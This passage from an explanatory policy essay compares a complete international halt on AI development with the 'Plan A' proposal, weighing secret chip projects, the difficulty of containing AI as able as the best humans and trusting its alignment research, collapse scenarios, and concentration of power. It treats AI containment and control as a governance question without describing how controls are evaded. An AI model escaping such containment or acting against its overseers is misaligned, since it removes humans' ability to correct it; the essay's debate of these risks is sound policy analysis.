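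The risk of secret projects is another reason to let legal AI development continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country using the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argued in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that smuggled chips could not keep pace. This depends on legal AI continuing to improve. If the monitored stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total did recently, the hidden share would fall below 0.1 per cent within three years. Under a complete halt, a secret project would only have to overtake the models that existed when the halt began.

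The MIRI researchers would answer that the third step is the dangerous one, since it requires people to contain AI as clever as the best humans and to trust its research on alignment. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which governments could shorten if alignment proved easier than expected. They also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, problems that Plan A's proponents hope its AI systems will help to solve.

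The two plans would also leave countries in different positions if they collapsed. If a halt collapsed after ten years, countries would resume the race with models like today's, better chips and perhaps little progress on alignment. If Plan A collapsed in 2036, they would already have AI as able as the best human researchers, so the race to superintelligence might take only months, but they would also know far more about how such systems behave. A halt is the better choice for someone who thinks human-level AI is too dangerous to contain, while Plan A is better for someone who trusts the containment but doubts that treaties last.

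The objection about power also applies to Plan A, which would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones closely monitored by all the parties, and would eventually give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to adopt, and its authors put its chances at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen. A complete halt would require both governments to give up more, though voters might accept it more readily than a plan under which AI could take most office jobs in the 2030s.
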